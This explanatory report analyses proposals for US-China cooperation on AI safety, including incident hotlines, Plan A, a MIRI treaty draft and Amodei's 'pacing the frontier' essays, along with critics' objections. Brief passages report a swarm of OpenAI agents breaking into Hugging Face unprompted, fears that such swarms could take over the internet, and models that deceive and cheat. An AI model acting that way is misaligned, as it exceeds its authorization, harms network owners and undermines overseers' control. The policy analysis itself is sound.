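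Hosts may also lack computing power. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. But testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Three servers with eight H200 chips each have about 3,400 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to load and run the model. Thorough tests of AI agents would need many copies running at once, but a country like Switzerland, whose national supercomputer has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, could run them.

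Qualified staff whom both sides see as neutral are harder to find. Testing AI models for biological or hacking abilities requires people who know the dangerous material, and governments usually require a security clearance before they share it. A Singaporean scientist with an American clearance would no longer look neutral to Beijing. The host would need its own vetting process that both governments accept, but neither likes to rely on another country's background checks.

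The number of venues is itself a problem, because it allows forum shopping, in which a government takes each subject to the body most likely to give it the answer it wants. China can take AI governance to the UN or WAICO, which have many developing countries as members, and the United States can take it to Pax Silica or the trade talks. Either can also refuse to discuss a subject in one venue because another is supposedly handling it. At a UN agency's summit in July 2026, a Chinese state institute launched its own international initiative on testing models.

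Spare venues helped when official contact lapsed in 2025, because researchers could still meet in Singapore, Shanghai and Dubai. The two governments could keep that benefit and limit forum shopping by naming one venue for each official task. Incident alerts, for example, would go only through the bilateral channel, so that neither government could ignore a warning by saying it should have gone to the UN.

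## Which proposals do critics call naive, and are they right?

Critics in both countries call cooperation on AI safety naive, but for different reasons. American sceptics don't trust China's word, while Chinese sceptics are suspicious of America's motives. Some of the people most afraid of AI think it is naive to expect hotlines and exchanges of views to achieve much while both countries keep racing.

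### Talk, but sign nothing

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the American case in *AI Dialogue with China*, shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. The paper welcomes talks but opposes any formal limit on AI development, because a limit holds back only the country that respects it. Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, announced in 1934 that it was leaving and then built warships without restriction, while its former partners had planned their navies around the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

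The naval example is weaker than it looks. Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, so its departure surprised nobody. Until 1934, Congress did not authorise enough new American cruisers and destroyers to reach the treaty limits, so it restricted those ships more tightly than the treaties did.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a better example. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, until a senior scientist defected in 1989. But the United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because President Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them. It would give up more by accepting a limit on AI, because American companies badly want to train larger models.

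R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, and that a lawful research programme looks just like an illicit one. This goes too far, since inspectors could count chips and researchers have begun to detect training from a data centre's electricity use. But a chip count is a weaker guide each year to how capable a model is, because developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power.

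The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, takes a slightly different position. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) doubts that guardrails will restrain China if nobody can enforce or verify them, which leaves some room for guardrails that can be enforced or verified. Harding wanted China to keep its May promises before Washington announced new ones. By September, Chinese soybean purchases had only just picked up, and a sale of Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart. The troubled Boeing sale is poor evidence of bad faith, though, because China reportedly feared depending on spare parts and support that Washington could later cut off.

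Other hawks think talks do harm even if they produce no agreement. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, complained of "zombie engagement", in which officials delay sanctions and export controls to avoid spoiling the next meeting. The complaint has some merit. Harding notes that a Taiwan arms package worth more than $14 billion was stuck in a White House review before the September summit. But talks do not always have this effect, since Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

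### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

American sceptics often cite the promise Presidents Xi and Obama made in September 2015 that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for companies' competitive advantage. The promise still allowed spying for national security, since both governments do it and neither intended to stop.

The United States had applied pressure beforehand. It charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to settle the matter before the summit.

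The evidence on compliance is mixed:

- In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies since the pledge. The first attempt came a day after it.
- In June 2016 another security company, FireEye, reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. The decline began in 2014, and the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before the pledge.
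- In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was by then well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing from dozens of companies.

Chinese hacking for profit probably fell for about two years. The timing suggests that the threat of sanctions did more to reduce it than the agreement itself. Security companies may also have missed some of the hacking, because China reorganised its military hackers at the end of 2015 and shifted work to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding.

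Kimmel says nobody could enforce the pledge because of the word "intent". Suppose Chinese hackers steal the design of an airliner's engine. China's state-owned aerospace companies build both civilian and military aircraft, so Beijing can say it wanted the design for defence, which the pledge allows. To prove otherwise, Washington would have to show where the files went. It might have such evidence from its own spies, but publishing it would reveal how they got it. The two governments also hadn't named anyone to judge disputes, and neither would have accepted the other's verdict.

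A rule for AI would be easier to enforce if it described an act that outsiders can see. One example is "No AI agent may enter the other country's networks without permission", at least when the victim can trace the agent. "No malicious use of AI" would be harder to enforce because it depends on a motive.

### Does China break its other promises?

Sceptics can cite other cases besides the 2015 pledge. In January 2020 China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The trade economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra, although the pandemic and the grounding of a Boeing airliner would have made the target hard to reach anyway.

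One counterexample is Xi's promise to Trump in December 2018 that China would control fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and all its chemical variants as a class. China kept the promise on 1 May 2019, and direct shipments of fentanyl to the United States fell to almost nothing. Chinese companies then sold the ingredients to Mexican gangs, which made the drug themselves, and Americans continued to die from it.

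In these cases, China kept its word when a promise named a specific public act by its own regulators. It fell short when the promise was expensive, and drifted away from one that nobody could define. This record doesn't show that China simply ignores what it signs. American sceptics are right to reject a training pause that relies on China's word because, on the made-up figures used earlier, it requires about 91% confidence in China. But the record gives little reason to refuse a written promise to staff an incident line.

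### Frozen in second place

Chinese critics have their own precedent in the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which China called a fraud and refused to join. The treaty would have made it much harder for China to build a bomb, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs. China tested its first bomb the next year and signed a ban on all tests only in 1996, after about 45 tests. The Japanese officers who wanted to leave the naval treaty had made the same complaint about its limit of three tons of Japanese battleships for every five American tons.

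Kimmel warns that Beijing may see a proposed AI deal as a covert way to contain China's rise. Chinese commentators have said so fairly directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his hope that chip controls and other measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who otherwise favours talks, thought Amodei was protecting his company from cheaper Chinese models.

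Such critics could already cite Anthropic's own statements. A commentary from Fudan University notes that the company published a report on AI leadership on 14 May 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing. In it, Anthropic argued that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against distillation and the evasion of export controls. It also said this lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, which it supports. A Chinese official could reasonably take this to mean that Americans want to negotiate once China has fallen further behind. Another Fudan commentary treats Anthropic's proposal for a pause as part of a "safety narrative" that the company began building early on.

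Some Chinese engineers distrust American AI companies more than they distrust the American government. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match Liu's programming skills within a year and mourns the loss, but keeps working because other companies would build the models anyway. Liu wants the best AI to be open and cheap, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. An agreement that restricted publishing model weights would take away the openness that Liu thinks makes the race tolerable.

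### Which limits would hold China back?

A limit's design determines whether it would keep China in second place. Suppose the best Chinese model is eight months behind the best American one, as the American testing institute CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that both countries would advance at the same speed without a limit. The table measures the gap in months of progress at that speed.

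| Rule | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| An incident channel or a published test protocol | It stays at eight months |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best American model | China draws level after eight months |
| Each country stops where it is | It lasts as long as the stop does |
| Both countries go at half speed | It stays at eight months, but China needs 16 months to reach today's American level |
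| Only the United States goes at half speed | China draws level after 16 months |
| The United States goes at half speed, and chip controls hold China to a quarter | It grows to 11 months after one year |

A common ceiling would therefore do the opposite of what Chinese critics fear, at least for model quality. But the United States would still have far more chips, so it could run many more copies of an equally good model. The critics are right about a freeze in place and about a slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls. They also have a case against limits on publishing model weights, which would hurt Chinese companies more than the leading American ones.

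Washington is not offering such an agreement. The Trump administration opposes a pause, and it limits China's access to chips without asking for China's consent. Its safety restrictions have so far fallen mainly on American companies. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, points out that the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI limit the release of one of its own, while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its scheme for reviewing new models.

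In late summer, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions for talks, one of which was that any rules must also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has largely met this condition, since several states are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Illinois will require outside audits of frontier models from 2028. But the administration keeps its own review scheme secret, so Chinese officials cannot check how strict it is.

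CCTV's other condition was that the two sides separate genuine security threats from technological competition. This could revive the problem of 2015, because the same restriction can both protect security and hold back a competitor. A chip used to train a hacking model can also train a rival to ChatGPT. The two governments would do better to list specific AI abilities, such as breaking into a power grid without human help, than to argue about why either of them wants a rule.

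### Are small steps enough?

People who want much larger agreements make the opposite complaint. They say that if AI could soon escape human control, a hotline would only help the US and China warn each other of an emergency while both kept making one more likely.

The Cold War record partly supports them. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. During those nine years of arms racing, the number of Soviet land-based missiles that could reach the United States rose from around 100 to about 1,500. The small steps did come before the large one, but the Soviet Union agreed to limits only when it had nearly caught up. If AI diplomacy moved at that speed, the channel agreed in September 2026 would lead to limits in 2035.

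Center for American Progress proposes something between a hotline and a treaty. It takes the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in 2026, and which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The letter asks for a deliberately slower pace in using AI to develop AI, but does not say how to bring it about. The think tank wanted the September talks to produce five things:

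- a line for urgent AI safety warnings
- a narrow definition of a security threat that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish research on aligning and controlling AI
- a statement by the two presidents on the loss of human control

The two governments established the line on paper and set a date for their next exchange, but they did not mention pacing. Two weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had dismissed a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

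The think tank's best argument is that self-interest can replace trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. Beijing probably thinks it can control its own companies, so it has more reason to fear an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. If so, China should want to know how Washington restrains its companies. But the same fear could also lead Beijing to build its own powerful AI faster, for protection.

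### Plan A

Plan A asks for much more. The AI Futures Project, an American group that writes detailed forecasts, presents it in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the plan to an arms control deal that still allows research on aligning and controlling AI.

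According to Kimmel, the two countries would declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. In *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), inspectors then track 98.5% of AI chips at audited sites, and AI advances quickly under joint rules in the early 2030s. The governments pause again in the mid-2030s, when models are as capable as human geniuses, so that researchers can work on alignment before anyone builds something smarter. The necessary verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

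Tracking 98.5% of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would leave about 300,000 untracked. If those were all H100s and one government secretly gathered them in one place, they could do about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, roughly 45 times what it took to train GPT-4. Such a site would be very hard to hide, and the compliant country would have far more chips. Still, the plan depends on the hidden chips being scattered or on the compliant country staying well ahead of them.

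Kimmel calls scenarios like Plan A "wide-eyed", mainly because China is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control depends on. That is a fair objection to expecting the plan by 2029, but it does not show that a smaller plan would control the danger.

Even some supporters of a slowdown call certain versions of it naive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly run pause could leave everyone worse off, because governments would have used up their political will and their lead while the stock of chips kept growing. When the pause ended, developers could use all those chips at once and advance faster than before. The article still considers a naive slowdown probably better than none, but expects a well-managed one to help much more.

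### The treaty draft of November 2025

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its main rules are these:

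- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about four times that.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site.
- Governments ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.
- Members can punish violations with sanctions and, if those fail, by disrupting a dangerous project.

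The limit of 16 chips is strict, because an unmonitored group that small is almost useless for training a large model. At the speed assumed for H100s in the earlier data centre example, 16 of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They would need about 18 days to reach the level of computation that requires approval, and about five years to reach the banned level.

The 16 chips would not stay useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach the same ability falls to a third each year. After three years it would be 1/27 of the original number, and the chips could do in about 67 days what had taken five years. The draft therefore bans research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could watch them through interviews, whistleblowers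 and intelligence work. The ban would put many of the world's best-known computer scientists under surveillance, for decades if necessary.

Scher and colleagues are more candid about the drawbacks of their draft treaty than most of its critics are. They say that it would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian rule, and that neither government is worried enough to sign it. They therefore suggest starting with confidence-building measures and openness, and adding limits as political will grows.

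Whether the treaty is worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The sacrifices the treaty requires will seem small to a reader who accepts that figure, but absurd to one who puts the chance at one in a million.

Another objection is that a halt might waste the time it gained. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the argument that researchers may need more capable models before they can learn how to align them. If so, stopping development would also stop most safety research.

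### Amodei's slowdown

Amodei accepts this objection for the past but not for the present. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says a pause in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into networks, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

In January 2026, Amodei had thought a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

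His plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

Almost every kind of critic objected to the essay. Leavy (2026) makes the American objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, while Global Times presented the same plan as an attack on China. These descriptions cannot both be right. As the table above shows, China catches up if only the United States slows down, but the American lead grows if chip controls slow China more than the new rules slow American companies. Amodei is relying on the controls, so his Chinese critics understand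 his aims better than Leavy does, though Leavy may be right about the result.

The warning about a Chinese lead is the least developed part of the argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities the lead concerns, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The answers affect cooperation because a government that expects to survive a period in second place needs less trust to agree to a limit.

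In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed American laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He welcomed the incident hotline and wanted coordination with China alongside firm export controls, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The AI Futures Project replied the next day that this was not enough. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is far shorter than that. Lifland therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or the treaty draft. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try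 to slow China down.

An American pause before any promise from China is a large gamble. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into such a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the risk is smaller than this estimate suggests, because Chinese companies build largely on American progress and would slow down too. According to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, he now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. One such rule might reserve 80% of a company's computing for serving customers and leave 20% for research.

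Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation and published research, so Kokotajlo is probably right that they would slow down, though nobody knows by how much. A domestic rule is at least easier to reverse than a treaty, and China could watch it working before deciding whether to copy it.

### What would each camp accept?

Xiao, whom Global Times quoted against Amodei, also says in *Beyond the AI Race* that sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic. Xiao recommends small, practical steps that let experts get used to working together. The table compares these steps with what the other critics would allow.

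| Critic | Would accept | Objects to |
|---|---|---|
| R Street | A hotline, voluntary norms, talks on military AI | Any binding limit on AI development |
| Harding | Talks, and commitments that someone can verify and enforce | Weaker chip controls |
| Xiao | Exchanges on testing, joint exercises, shared terms, incident communication | Treating AI as a race |
| CCTV's post | Joint testing, and possibly regulation, of truly dangerous abilities | Rules that spare American companies |
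| Center for American Progress | A hotline, a working group on pacing, open alignment research | Leaving companies to police themselves |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside companies, speed limits, coordination with China | A full pause, weaker chip controls |
| AI Futures Project | An American pause, then a verified slowdown deal | Relying on a domestic slowdown alone |
| Scher and colleagues | Small steps that build up to a treaty | Waiting to stop until models are dangerous |

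None of these critics object to an incident channel, but they support it for incompatible reasons. R Street likes a hotline because it does not limit American companies, while Scher and colleagues want early steps of this kind because limits could follow. They could work together to open the channel, but would oppose each other as soon as someone proposed using its reports to decide when training should stop.

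The larger proposals face a different obstacle, disagreement over inspections. American sceptics will not accept a limit without them, and Chinese officials are wary of them while the United States is ahead and could use what it learned to tighten its chip controls. A treaty would have to give China something in return for allowing inspections, such as a common ceiling or more chips. Harding and Amodei both oppose giving China more chips, and a common ceiling would end the American lead that Trump has promised to keep.
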